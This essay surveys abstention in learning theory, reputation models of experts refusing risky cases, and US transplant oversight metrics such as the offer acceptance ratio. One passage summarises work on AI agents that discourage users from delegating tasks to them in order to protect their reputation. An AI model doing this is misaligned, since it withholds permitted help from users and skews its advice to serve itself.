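Learning takes more observations when outcomes are random. In Li and colleagues' analysis, estimating a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, takes (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) observations. For an estimate within 5 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error, that is 738 tosses. A surgeon learning the success rate of a rare operation this way would perform far fewer than 738 in a career.

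Forbidding mistakes can also force a learner to decline a very large number of cases. Suppose an organ is suitable only if it passes every test on an unknown list, drawn from n possible tests. A learner that guesses "unsuitable" when in doubt makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 tests, that means at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers.

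Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum studied the range between these two extremes, in which the learner may make a limited number of mistakes. When the remaining rules disagree about a yes-or-no question, the learner counts the rules that give the less common answer. If there are few enough that it could still find the right rule among them after a mistake, it gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the correct answer then eliminates the rules that got the question wrong.

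The table gives the number of "I don't know" answers that is always enough when there are 100 possible rules. It assumes that one of the rules is right, that the answers contain no errors, and that the learner finds out when it makes a mistake.

| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 |

Allowing one mistake reduces the worst-case number of "I don't know" answers from 99 to 12, and allowing a second reduces it only to 6. If the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for saying "I don't know", allowing one mistake gives the lowest worst-case total, 10 + 12 = 22, compared with 99 when no mistakes are allowed.

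A learner can also treat "I don't know" as a reason to act. In another example from Li and colleagues, a traveller takes the middle of three routes and finds that it costs 13. A simple formula that fits the costs so far predicts 14 for each of the other two, so the traveller keeps to the middle route and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A learner that checks which costs it can work out from its observations will notice that it doesn't know the top route's cost and will try that route. Trying the unknown option is a good policy when the worst result is a slow journey, but not when a patient could die.

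### Abstaining for less than the price of a guess

A weather forecaster who declines to say whether it will rain still finds out the next day. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) studies a learner in this position. In each round, the learner sees the yes-or-no predictions of N experts, then makes its own prediction or abstains. The penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one, and c for abstaining. The value of c is below 0.5 because a random guess has an average penalty of 0.5.

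Regret is the learner's total cost minus that of the expert who turns out to be the best. Without abstention, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With abstention, Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that the expected regret is at most

**ln N / (2(1 − 2c)),**

however many rounds there are. With ten experts and c = 0.4, the bound is 5.8. If c is 0.49, barely less than the cost of a guess, it is 57.6. For comparison, the standard guarantee without abstention is 107 after 10,000 rounds and 1,073 after a million.

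The method gives each expert a weight that shrinks with every mistake the expert makes. The learner always abstains when the weight is split evenly between "yes" and "no", and never abstains when all the weight is on one side. With 90% of the weight on "yes", it abstains a fifth of the time and otherwise answers "yes".

Suppose a share r of the weight is on the wrong answer. A learner that copied an expert at random, in proportion to weight, would lose r on average. The abstaining learner's average loss is lower by (1 − 2c) times the smaller of r and 1 − r. This reduction is largest when the weight is evenly split, and over time the reductions offset the losses from finding out which expert is best.

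The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes, as long as the opponent cannot predict the learner's random choices. A learner that did not randomise could have regret of at least cT/2 after T rounds. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also prove that, for c between 0.25 and 0.5 and with enough rounds, no method can improve on their result by more than a constant factor.

Low regret does not guarantee good predictions. If the best expert is wrong 30% of the time, the learner may do nearly as badly. If a refusal penalty raises c to 0.5, abstaining has the same expected loss as guessing, and the regret can again grow with the number of rounds.

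### Several treatments to choose from

A forecaster learns how every expert did in each round, but a doctor choosing between treatments sees only the result of the one the patient received. Researchers call the doctor's situation a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

Yang, Jin and Tan (2024), in *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*, let an agent abstain after choosing one of K treatments but before seeing the result. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty and spares the agent the consequences of the result, which it still sees. Regret is the shortfall from always using the best treatment, and in the main version each abstention adds a fixed amount c to it.

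Each treatment's results are normally distributed around its average, with a variance of 1. With K treatments, T rounds and a penalty of c for each abstention, the lowest worst-case regret is of the order of √(KT) or cT, whichever is smaller. When c is below √(K/T), which is 0.02 for four treatments and 10,000 rounds, the agent can achieve this by abstaining every time. When c is higher, abstaining improves the worst case by at most a constant factor, although it can still help in easier cases.

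One simulation in the paper has seven treatments, six of which are 0.3 worse than the best, and a penalty of 0.1 for abstaining. In the long run, the lowest possible regret grows as 40 ln T without abstention and about 13 ln T with it. The agent must try the inferior treatments just as often to learn that they are inferior, but abstaining reduces the regret from each trial from 0.3 to 0.1.

This kind of abstention differs from a surgeon's refusal because the agent still sees the result after abstaining. Yang and colleagues point out that otherwise the agent would use up a round and learn nothing.

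### When declining reveals nothing

In *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (2024), declining gives a reward of zero and reveals nothing about the other actions. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no single mistake can be ruinous. Most learning methods need a limit like this because they work by trial and error.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the lower limit on rewards. Abstaining earns 0, and acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent starts with the information that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation and that the reward changes with distance from that situation at a rate of at most L.

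If very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret, so caution is necessary.

But caution can also prevent learning. Suppose an agent has T rounds, and every situation it meets is at a distance T from the familiar one. Acting may always earn 1, or it may always earn 1 − LT, which is a loss that grows with T. An agent that acts once to find out risks losing about LT points, and an agent that never acts may give up T points. Either way, the regret can be proportional to T, so no method can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

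A method by Liaw and Plaut does achieve this when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The agent always abstains at distances greater than about ln T, which is 13.8 for a million rounds. It divides the nearer situations into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there is harmful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) plus the number of situations beyond the limit, where n is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million rounds, the first part is about 10,000 with one feature and 316,000 with ten, so the guarantee is weak for anything as complicated as a patient. The agent must also know L and how noisy the rewards are.

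Some agents can also learn by asking for advice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) recommends that AI systems used for high-stakes decisions have a designated supervisor to consult. Similarly, a junior surgeon can call a senior colleague and learn from the colleague's decision rather than by risking a patient's life.

A scoring rule can also encourage learning without encouraging recklessness by penalizing only unnecessary refusals. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner that sees ordinary cases mixed with cases an opponent has planted. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the case was ordinary. The learner never finds out which cases were planted, so it does not know which of its abstentions counted against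 it.

They assume that the right answers follow one of a set of rules, and that the opponent chooses the planted cases in advance. The set's complexity, d, is the largest number of cases for which the rules allow every combination of yes and no answers. Over T cases, for any α of at least 0 and less than 1, the learner can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its expected charged abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−α). Ignoring constants, over a million cases it could make 1,000 mistakes and 1,000d charged abstentions, or 100 mistakes and 10,000d charged abstentions. For some sets of rules, no method can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

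Hiding the answer after each abstention barely changes these bounds, but knowing the distribution of ordinary cases in advance changes them a lot. A learner that knows this distribution, and sees the answer even after abstaining, can keep its mistakes to the order of d × ln T and expect no more than two penalized abstentions, even if the opponent reacts to its choices. Scoring surgeons this way would require a reviewer to decide, after each refusal, whether the surgeon should have accepted the patient.

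## Scoring an expert of unknown skill over time

A regulator can usually judge a surgeon's skill only by the results of the surgeon's operations, which also depend on luck, and often can't see which patients the surgeon avoided. Each result affects the surgeon's reputation with the regulator, so the surgeon may turn a patient away to protect it, even when operating would be best for the patient. Economists study this problem with models in which an expert is either good or bad and knows which, while everyone else must infer it from the expert's record.

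### The honest mechanic

In most such models, concern for reputation makes people behave better, but in Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), it prevents a trade that would have benefited everyone.

Motorists arrive one at a time, and each decides whether to hire a mechanic. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, but only the mechanic can tell which. A motorist gains u from the right repair, loses w from the wrong one, and gets 0 by not hiring the mechanic, where w is larger than u. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so he wants to do the right repair. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Motorists know which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

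Suppose the right repair is worth u = 1 to a motorist and the wrong one is worth −w = −2. A bad mechanic does the right repair half the time, so hiring one is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 on average. If good mechanics are honest, a motorist should hire as long as the chance that the mechanic is bad is below two thirds.

Motorists start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each new engine doubles the odds that he is bad. After seven in a row the chance is 56%, and after eight it is 72%, which is too high for anyone to hire him. A single tune-up proves he is honest, because a bad mechanic never does one.

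Now take a good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row, all of them worn out, and whose eighth customer also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he earns 1 and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 today, but he proves that he is good and can earn 1 from every later customer. Let δ be the value to him of earning 1 from the next customer instead of this one. The later customers are together worth δ/(1 − δ), so he prefers the tune-up when −2 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1, or δ > 0.75. For any u and w, the condition is

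**δ > (u + w) / (2u + w).**

The eighth motorist can work out that a patient mechanic (δ above 0.75) would give her a tune-up whatever her car needed. That is worth −0.5 to her, so she stays away. Fitting a seventh new engine would therefore end the mechanic's business, so he would refuse to fit that one as well. The seventh motorist then stays away too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, so nobody ever hires him, even though there is a 99% chance that he is good.

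This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved himself. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) also gives the result without that assumption. Motorists may then hire the mechanic occasionally, but a good mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the conditions that cause the collapse. Customers must be free to stay away. Any conduct that would attract them must sometimes produce a result that looks bad, and the expert must have a harmful way of making that result less likely. Surgery meets these conditions because even good surgeons lose patients, and a surgeon can avoid deaths by refusing risky cases. The paper also shows that letting motorists find out whether the repairs worked solves the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate.

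Adding mechanics who are honest whatever the consequences helps only if there are enough of them. With u = 1 and w = 2, motorists always hire if they think the chance of meeting such a mechanic is more than one in three. When bad mechanics and unconditionally honest ones are both rare, the honest ones have to be far more common than the bad ones to prevent the collapse.

A similar difficulty arises when experts mainly want to keep their jobs. In *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) study an employer who can benefit only from a good expert, though both good and bad experts want to stay employed as long as possible. They conclude that reputational incentives in this setting can be "exceedingly strong".

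Bypass surgery did not collapse when New York published its surgeons' results, so the mechanic example is a poor guide to the effects of report cards. Among other things, it leaves out anyone who cares about the future of the trade. Each motorist buys one repair and has no reason to risk a bad one so that later motorists can learn about the mechanic. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable when all the parties have long-run aims, as a regulator does.

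### A surgeon with a hidden type

In a 2007 working paper, which Stanford also issued as a discussion paper, Fong asks what scoring scheme such a regulator should choose. EconPapers lists no journal version, so the results may never have gone through a journal's review.

A surgeon in this model is good or bad for life and knows which. At every moment the surgeon either treats all the patients who come or secretly avoids the risky ones, for example by giving them a different procedure that the score doesn't cover. The regulator sees a running total of outcomes, X, which changes according to

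**dX = μ dt + σ dZ.**

The first term is a steady drift, μ, which is higher for a good surgeon. The second is random noise of size σ. Avoiding risky patients raises the drift by k but lowers the surgeon's payoff from 1 to 1 − ζ (zeta). The gain k is larger for a bad surgeon, whose results suffer more from difficult cases.

The table shows the values in Fong's first numerical example, where ζ is 0.4 for both surgeons. The benefit to patients is relative to what they would get without this surgeon.

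| Surgeon | Choice | Drift of outcomes | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | treats everyone | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Good | avoids risky patients | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bad | treats everyone | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Bad | avoids risky patients | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Avoiding risky patients leaves a good surgeon's patients worse off by 0.4 and a bad surgeon's patients better off by 0.8. For example, a patient might have a 30% chance of survival if the surgeon refuses, a 40% chance if a good surgeon operates and a 20% chance if a bad one does. Refusal by the good surgeon then lowers the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, while refusal by the bad surgeon raises it by 10.

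The table also shows why outcomes alone are misleading. A bad surgeon who avoids risky patients has better results (0.9) than a good surgeon who treats everyone (0.8).

### When a surgeon starts avoiding patients

The regulator turns outcomes into a score, and the score decides the surgeon's future. Let Y be the score's sensitivity, meaning how much a one-unit improvement in outcomes is worth to the surgeon through its effect on the score. Avoiding risky patients improves outcomes by k, which is worth Yk, and costs ζ. The surgeon avoids them when Yk is at least ζ, or

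**Y ≥ ζ/k.**

In the example, the good surgeon starts avoiding risky patients at a sensitivity of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the bad surgeon at 0.4/0.4 = 1. If both surgeons faced the same sensitivity, the regulator could set it at 1.5. The bad surgeon would then avoid risky patients and the good one would treat everyone, which is the best outcome for patients.

The same score sensitivity can affect a good surgeon and a bad one differently, because a rise in the score can be worth more to one than to the other. Close to dismissal, it is worth much more to the good surgeon, who can expect to recover if given the chance. If it is worth more than twice as much, any score sensitive enough to make the bad surgeon avoid risky patients makes the good surgeon avoid them too.

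### The best scheme

The regulator does best to offer two schemes and let the surgeon choose. The scheme for bad surgeons has a constant sensitivity of ζ/k, here 1, which is just enough to make them avoid risky patients. It continues until the score falls low enough for dismissal or rises high enough for tenure. The regulator stops scoring surgeons who get tenure, so the bad ones then treat everyone and do harm. Fong accepts this because the scheme has to be as attractive to a bad surgeon as pretending to be good.

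The scheme for good surgeons divides scores from 0 to 1 into four regions. The boundaries below are for the first example.

| Score | Region | What the good surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dismissal | stops operating |
| above 0, up to about 0.2 | High sensitivity, the "hot seat" | avoids risky patients |
| about 0.2 to just below 1 | Low sensitivity, the "benefit of the doubt" | treats everyone |
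| 1 | Tenure | treats everyone |

Fong's model has no money in it, so tenure is the only reward and dismissal the only punishment. Dismissal also protects patients from a surgeon who is probably bad. A temporary suspension would also punish the surgeon, but the regulator would learn nothing during it, so Fong finds that dismissal should be permanent.

The region of low sensitivity lets a surgeon with a good record accept risky patients with little fear of the consequences. Near the top of that region, even a bad surgeon posing as a good one would treat everyone, because they would lose more by avoiding risky patients than they would gain from a better score. The bad surgeon's results would then be much worse than a good surgeon's (0.5 against 0.8), which helps the regulator tell them apart.

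The hot seat is harder to justify, because good surgeons in it turn away patients they should treat. But if only bad surgeons avoided risky patients, their results would look better than the good surgeons' and the score would mislead the regulator. When both avoid risky patients, the good surgeon's results are better again, at 1.0 to the bad surgeon's 0.9.

The regulator could instead lower the sensitivity until neither surgeon avoided anyone, which would widen the gap in results to 0.3. But a good surgeon's score pulls ahead at a speed equal to the gap multiplied by the sensitivity the bad surgeon faces. The bad surgeon treats everyone only if the sensitivity is at most 1, which limits the speed to 0.3. When both surgeons avoid risky patients, the gap is only 0.1, but the sensitivity has no upper limit, and any value above 3 separates the surgeons faster. Good surgeons' patients are worse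 off in the meantime so that later patients are less likely to meet a bad surgeon.

If half of all surgeons are good, a surgeon in the good scheme should start at a score of about 0.64, well inside the lenient region. Patients' average benefit would be (1.0 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 with no evaluation, and (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 if the regulator knew each surgeon's type and could dictate whom to treat. Fong calculates that the two schemes close 42% of this gap, raising the average to about 0.47.

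The share of the gap that the schemes close depends on the numbers chosen. It is 64% when the bad surgeon's outcomes are so poor that avoiding risky patients can't make them look better than an honest good surgeon's. It falls to 21.8% when avoiding patients lowers the good surgeon's utility by 0.1 and the bad surgeon's by 0.8. The good surgeon then starts avoiding risky patients at a sensitivity of 0.5 and the bad surgeon not until 2, which is the reverse of what the regulator wants.

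### Close to a cut-off

In Fong's scheme, surgeons closest to dismissal are under the most pressure to avoid risky patients. Even the good surgeon, who is completely altruistic in the model, turns such patients away when close to dismissal, because a dismissed surgeon can't help anybody.

An ordinary limit on deaths has a similar effect, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a hospital dismisses any surgeon with six or more patient deaths in a year. A surgeon has 20 routine operations left this year, each with a 3% risk of death, and is considering an extra patient with a 20% risk. The table shows how much accepting this patient adds to the chance of dismissal.

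| Deaths so far | Chance of dismissal without this patient | Chance if this patient dies | Added by accepting the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 2.1% | 12.0% | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 12.0% | 45.6% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 45.6% | 100% | 10.9 points |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The patient is equally ill in every row, but the surgeon with five deaths risks almost 30 times as much by operating as the surgeon with two. A surgeon who has already reached the limit risks nothing more, and may accept anyone until the year ends. This can't happen in Fong's scheme, because dismissal takes effect as soon as the score reaches zero.

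Bad luck can put a good surgeon in the row with five deaths. The limit mostly causes harmful refusals if most surgeons near it are there through bad luck, but many of the refusals help patients if most of those surgeons are bad. How strict a scheme should be therefore depends on the share of good surgeons. As that share rises, Fong's regulator starts surgeons at a higher score, and when the share is high enough, the best scheme gives everyone tenure from the start without scoring them.

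Fong also finds that the regulator can get the best possible result without telling patients anything about a surgeon's score until dismissal. Published report cards, by contrast, let patients and referring doctors react to every change. This doesn't settle whether report cards should be public, because Fong doesn't model how patients choose between surgeons.

### How much depends on the assumptions

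Real surgeons vary in skill by degree, and they can improve. Fong considers one kind of improvement, in which a bad surgeon becomes good after enough supervised practice, provided the surgeon makes an effort that nobody can observe. The best scheme for bad surgeons is then a fixed-length training programme that ignores their outcomes, followed by entry to the scheme for good surgeons. Fong assumes that a supervised bad surgeon's patients do better when the surgeon doesn't turn away the risky ones, so supervision removes the reason to put pressure on the surgeon through the score.

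The assumption that surgeons know how skilled they are is doubtful, since the surgeons in Kolstad's study learned about their performance from the report card. A surgeon who mistakenly believes they are good might choose the wrong scheme.

To find the best that any scheme could achieve, Fong assumed that the good surgeon is an altruist, so ζ reflects the harm to patients. If a good surgeon personally lost only 0.1 by refusing risky patients, while the patients still lost 0.4, the surgeon would start avoiding them at a sensitivity of 0.5 instead of 2. Fees for operating raise ζ, so the surgeon can tolerate a higher sensitivity before avoiding risky patients.

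A more serious difficulty is that the regulator may not keep its promises. A surgeon's choice of scheme reveals whether the surgeon is good or bad. The regulator would then like to give the good ones tenure immediately, and to dismiss the bad ones if patients would be better off without them. A bad surgeon who expected this would choose the scheme meant for good surgeons, and the choice would no longer distinguish the two. Fong assumes that the regulator can commit to both schemes in advance.

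Later work suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. Aghion and Jackson (2016), in *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, study a voter or employer who can't see how competent a leader is and can only punish the leader by dismissal. Only risky decisions reveal the leader's competence. Aghion and Jackson find that if the employer can't commit to a dismissal policy, the result can be worse than replacing the leader every period, and that term limits improve it. Dutta and Yanni (2017), in *On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk*, find that a two-term limit helps the employer considerably.

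### If the regulator could see refusals

Fong assumes that refusals are hidden. Transfers to another hospital are visible in principle, but Fong notes that surgeons could use them to improve their results because no report card counted them. The paper leaves the monitoring of refusals to later research.

Within Fong's model, monitoring would help a lot. The regulator could require every surgeon in the good scheme to treat everyone. A bad surgeon pretending to be good would then have results of 0.5, against 0.8 for a good surgeon, with no way to improve them. The regulator could make the score as sensitive as it liked without causing any refusals. Surgeons in the bad scheme would still have to refuse risky patients, so a refusal would break the rules only in the good scheme.

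This works because all risky patients in the model are alike, so a good surgeon should accept every one of them. If some are like E and others like F, a ban on refusals harms the ones like F. The regulator would need to know the reasons for each refusal as well as the refusal itself. Aghion and Jackson use that case as a benchmark. If the employer sees the same evidence as the leader, it can dismiss any leader who acts against the evidence, so leaders make the right choices. The employer then only has to decide how long to keep each leader.

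The regulator would usually see the refusal but not the evidence behind it, so refusing has the added benefit of hiding the expert's ability. Camara and Dupuis studied this in 2015, in work that *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises. Their expert cares only about reputation and advises against action too often, because the audience learns less about an expert who gives that advice. A higher initial reputation can make the expert less credible. *The Confidence Game*, which is about people delegating tasks to AI systems, adds a payment each time the user delegates, so an agent that discourages delegation gives up that payment.

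Aghion and Jackson find that two kinds of scheme work best when the employer can commit to one but can't see the leader's evidence. One is probation followed by permanent tenure, which resembles the top of Fong's scheme. The other dismisses leaders who perform badly and randomly replaces some of those who make safe decisions that reveal nothing. This random replacement is a refusal penalty in which the leader risks losing the job instead of points.

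A simple calculation shows how large that chance would have to be for a surgeon. Let f be the chance of dismissal after a death and r the chance after a refusal. A surgeon who cares only about keeping the job operates when (1 − p)f is less than r, or

**p > 1 − r/f.**

If a refusal is half as likely as a death to end the surgeon's career, the surgeon operates only on patients with a better than even chance of survival. The surgeon accepts E, whose chance is 10%, only if a refusal is more than 90% as likely as a death to end the surgeon's career. Above 95%, the surgeon also operates on F.

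## Transplant programmes: measuring refusals as well as survival

Unlike Fong's regulator, transplant regulators in the United States can see refusals, because a national computer system records each organ offer and the hospital's answer. Since July 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the system, has used these answers, alongside patient survival, to score transplant programmes.

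### How an offer works

*Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* describes how, after a hospital decides to go ahead with a donation, an organ procurement organisation collects information about the donor and enters it into OPTN's matching system. The system ranks the compatible patients, and the organ is offered first to the top-ranked patient's programme. Someone there, usually a surgeon, may decline it, and the offer then moves down the list. According to Penn Medicine, the reasons for declining include the donor's age, an organ of the wrong size, and a belief that a lower-ranked patient is in greater danger.

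A programme that declines a kidney offer does not have to tell the patient about the offer or give its reasons. Husain, King and colleagues (2019) note in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* that a donated kidney is typically offered to seven patients before a programme accepts it, and that a quarter of transplanted kidneys are offered to at least 73.

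A transplant programme can be right to refuse a usable organ, because the patient stays on the list and may receive a better one later.

### Oversight by one-year survival

OPTN used to choose programmes for review by two rates, the share of transplanted organs (grafts) still working after one year and the share of recipients still alive. Cleveland Clinic's *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation* explains that Medicare explicitly linked its funding to similar results in 2007. These rates were risk-adjusted but attempt-only, meaning they counted only transplants that took place. Refusing a doubtful kidney therefore didn't count against a programme on either rate, even if the patient then died waiting.

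*The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume* covers 203 American kidney programmes between January 2007 and July 2009. Forty-six of them had significantly lower graft or patient survival than expected at least once. These programmes cut their volume by an average of 22.4 transplants, while the others added an average of 7.8.

Caution may explain the cuts, but patients and referring doctors may also have avoided programmes with poor results. The total number of transplants did not fall. 46 programmes lost 22.4 transplants each, or about 1,030 altogether, while 157 gained 7.8 each, or about 1,220. If the low-rated programmes were worse, some patients may have benefited from going elsewhere. But the patients one programme turned away were not necessarily the ones another accepted.

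Programmes with low ratings also removed more people from their waiting lists. *Wait List Removals and Transplant Rates Are Significantly Associated with Transplant Center Performance Oversight* (Schold, Buccini and colleagues, 2016) examined 315,796 kidney candidates between 2007 and 2014. Programmes that had received a low rating recorded 68.0 removals per 1,000 years of follow-up for patients being too sick or for "other" reasons, compared with 44.6 at programmes that had not. Removals increased with the number of low ratings a programme had received.

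Patients removed from the list by low-rated programmes were less likely to die afterwards than those removed by other programmes, which suggests that they were healthier. Within the low-rated programmes, removals rose by 28.6 per 1,000 years after the rating and transplants fell by 11.9. Programmes under review may have removed people who no longer wanted a transplant, which could explain the extra removals and the lower death rate but not the fall in transplants. The programmes' results had also worsened before the rating, and whatever caused that may have affected later removals and transplants.

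National figures are less informative because they have no comparison group. Kidney transplants rose every year from 1989 to 2006 and then levelled off, while the number of candidates kept growing. The timing fits Medicare's new rules, but the supply of donors may also have changed.

### What refusals cost patients

*Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* (2022) summarises a study by Goldberg and colleagues of 23,740 livers. Programmes accepted 37.4% of them for the first-ranked patient. Adjusted for organ quality and how ill the patients were, acceptance rates for first-ranked offers ranged from 15.7% to 58.1% across programmes. Each 5-percentage-point fall in a programme's acceptance rate was associated with 27% higher odds that a patient would die on the waiting list.

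If that figure held across the whole range, the odds of death would be more than seven times as high at the most cautious programme as at the least cautious. Refusals alone may not account for such a large difference, because programmes also differ in the patients they list, their staffing and the number of nearby hospitals competing for organs. The adjustment covers only what the registry records.

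Patients who are too ill for surgery could also produce this pattern. If such a patient stays at the top of a programme's list, the programme may refuse one liver after another until the patient dies. This lowers its acceptance rate and raises its death rate, although no liver would have helped. Programmes did repeatedly refuse offers for the same patients. Penn Medicine reports that programmes accepted 48% of first offers to the 13,255 top-ranked patients. Combined with the overall total, this implies that they accepted only about 24% of later offers to the same people.

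Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern for hearts. Programmes' adjusted acceptance rates for hearts offered to their first-ranked patients ranged from 12.3% to 61.5%, and each 10% increase was associated with 27% lower mortality on the waiting list. Five-year survival after a transplant was no worse at programmes that accepted more hearts, which counts against the idea that they were taking hearts they should have refused.

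Husain and colleagues followed 280,041 kidney transplant candidates who received at least one offer between 2008 and 2015. About 9% died on the list, and 21% left it for reasons other than death or a transplant. Those who died had received a median of 16 offers, compared with 17 for those who got a kidney from a deceased donor. Programmes attributed 92.6% of refusals to the quality of the organ or donor, and 87.1% even among the best tenth of kidneys.

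All these kidneys eventually went to another patient, so someone considered them good enough. But a kidney can suit one patient and not another, and the patients who died were older and more often diabetic. The odds of dying on the list were higher in states where patients who died had received more offers, but Husain and colleagues acknowledge that people who wait longer collect more offers.

The study also cannot show how many lives programmes would have saved in total by refusing fewer kidneys. If a programme had accepted a kidney for the first patient, the person who actually received it would have gone on waiting. A refusal still does harm when the second patient gains less from the organ, or when the organ deteriorates before reaching that patient.

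The loss is clearer when nobody uses the organ. Mohan and colleagues, cited in *Risk Aversion*, found that American hospitals discarded 17.3% of the kidneys recovered between 2000 and 2015. When hospitals discarded one of a donor's kidneys and transplanted the other, more than 90% of the transplanted kidneys were still working a year later, not counting recipients who died. Comparing kidneys from the same donor removes most differences in donor quality, though a surgeon may have seen damage to only one of them. Stewart and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in discards between 1987 and 2015 to the use of a wider range of donors, so changes in surgeons' behaviour would explain a smaller part.

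### Four measures instead of two

OPTN's board replaced the old rates with four new measures in December 2021. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) calculates them for OPTN. The table lists the measures, with dates from OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring* and thresholds from SRTR's *For Transplant Center Professionals*.

| Measure, compared with similar cases nationally | In use since | Period covered | Threshold for reviewing an adult programme |
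|---|---|---|---|
| Graft failures in the first 90 days | July 2022 | 2.5 years | above 2.25 times the expected rate |
| Graft failures from day 90 to one year, among grafts that lasted 90 days | July 2022 | 2.5 years | above 2.25 times the expected rate |
| Offer acceptance ratio | July 2023 | 1 year | below 0.30 |
| Deaths before a transplant | July 2024 | 2 years | above 1.75 times the expected rate |

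OPTN reviews a programme when there is a more than 50% chance that its true ratio is beyond the threshold. For children's programmes, the thresholds are 1.6 for both graft measures, 0.35 for acceptance and 1.75 for deaths before a transplant.

The graft measures still cover only patients who had a transplant, and a recipient's death counts as a graft failure. The second graft measure ends one year after the transplant, so a programme still has a reason to keep a patient like Darryl Young alive until then.

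In March 2025 the adult threshold for both graft measures rose from 1.75 to 2.25, which gave programmes more room to accept risky organs before facing a review. *Risk Aversion* supports more tolerance of this kind and argues that a unit with no bad outcomes is too cautious.

OPTN also relies on risk adjustment to keep programmes from refusing risky organs. A liver from a donor whose heart has stopped has about a 60% higher risk of failure than one from a brain-dead donor, so the risk-adjustment model raises the expected failures of a programme that uses one. OPTN accepts that the model cannot adjust for every risk, so a programme may still gain by refusing organs that its surgeons consider riskier than the model predicts.

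SRTR's measure of deaths before transplant makes it harder for a programme to improve its record by removing patients from the list, because deaths after removal still count against the programme. SRTR stops counting 60 days after removal if patients were removed because they recovered, and it doesn't count deaths after a transfer to another programme. The low-rated kidney programmes in Schold's study would therefore have had less to gain from removals. But a programme can still decline to list a patient.

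None of the four measures follows each patient from listing to a fixed date. Deaths before and after transplant affect different measures. SRTR also calculates a figure closer to the whole-caseload outcome, mortality after listing, which covers everyone on the list whether or not they later have a transplant. OPTN does not use this figure to choose programmes for review.

### The acceptance ratio

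OPTN (2022) defines the ratio as

**(acceptances + 2) / (expected acceptances + 2).**

For each offer, SRTR's model estimates the chance that a typical programme would accept it. The estimate depends on the donor, the patient, the distance between them and how many patients have already had the offer. The sum of these chances is the expected number of acceptances.

Adding 2 to both actual and expected acceptances moves small programmes' ratios towards 1. A programme with three expected acceptances that accepts nothing has a ratio of 2/5 = 0.40, which is above the threshold for review. A programme with 20 expected acceptances would avoid review with five, a quarter of the expected number, because its ratio would be 7/22 = 0.32. Four acceptances would give 6/22 = 0.27 and trigger a review.

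Most refusals of unwanted organs never enter the ratio.

| What happens | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| The programme refuses and a patient further down the list receives the organ | counts as a refusal |
| The programme refuses and nobody receives the organ | none |
| The programme says yes provisionally, but a programme with priority takes the organ | none |
| The programme says yes, gets priority and then declines, and a later patient receives the organ | counts as a refusal |
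| The programme's own filter blocks the offer | none |

The ratio also leaves out most offers to patients who need more than one organ. SRTR ignores the reason a programme gives for refusing.

This measure penalises refusals much less than counting each one as a failure would. Suppose a programme has 20 acceptances and 20 expected, for a ratio of 1.00. It refuses a kidney that a typical programme would accept half the time, and another patient receives it. The ratio falls to 22/22.5 = 0.98. If a typical programme would accept the kidney only 1% of the time, the ratio stays at 1.00 to two decimal places. If nobody takes the kidney, the ratio does not change. If OPTN instead divided acceptances by all offers, each of these refusals would lower the rate by the same amount.

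Accepting any of these kidneys would raise the ratio by about 0.04 compared with refusing it. A programme that wanted the highest ratio would therefore accept them all, just as it would if refusals counted as failures. The low threshold for review makes this less of a problem, since a programme with a ratio of 1.00 need not raise it to avoid a review. The graft measures also discourage reckless transplants.

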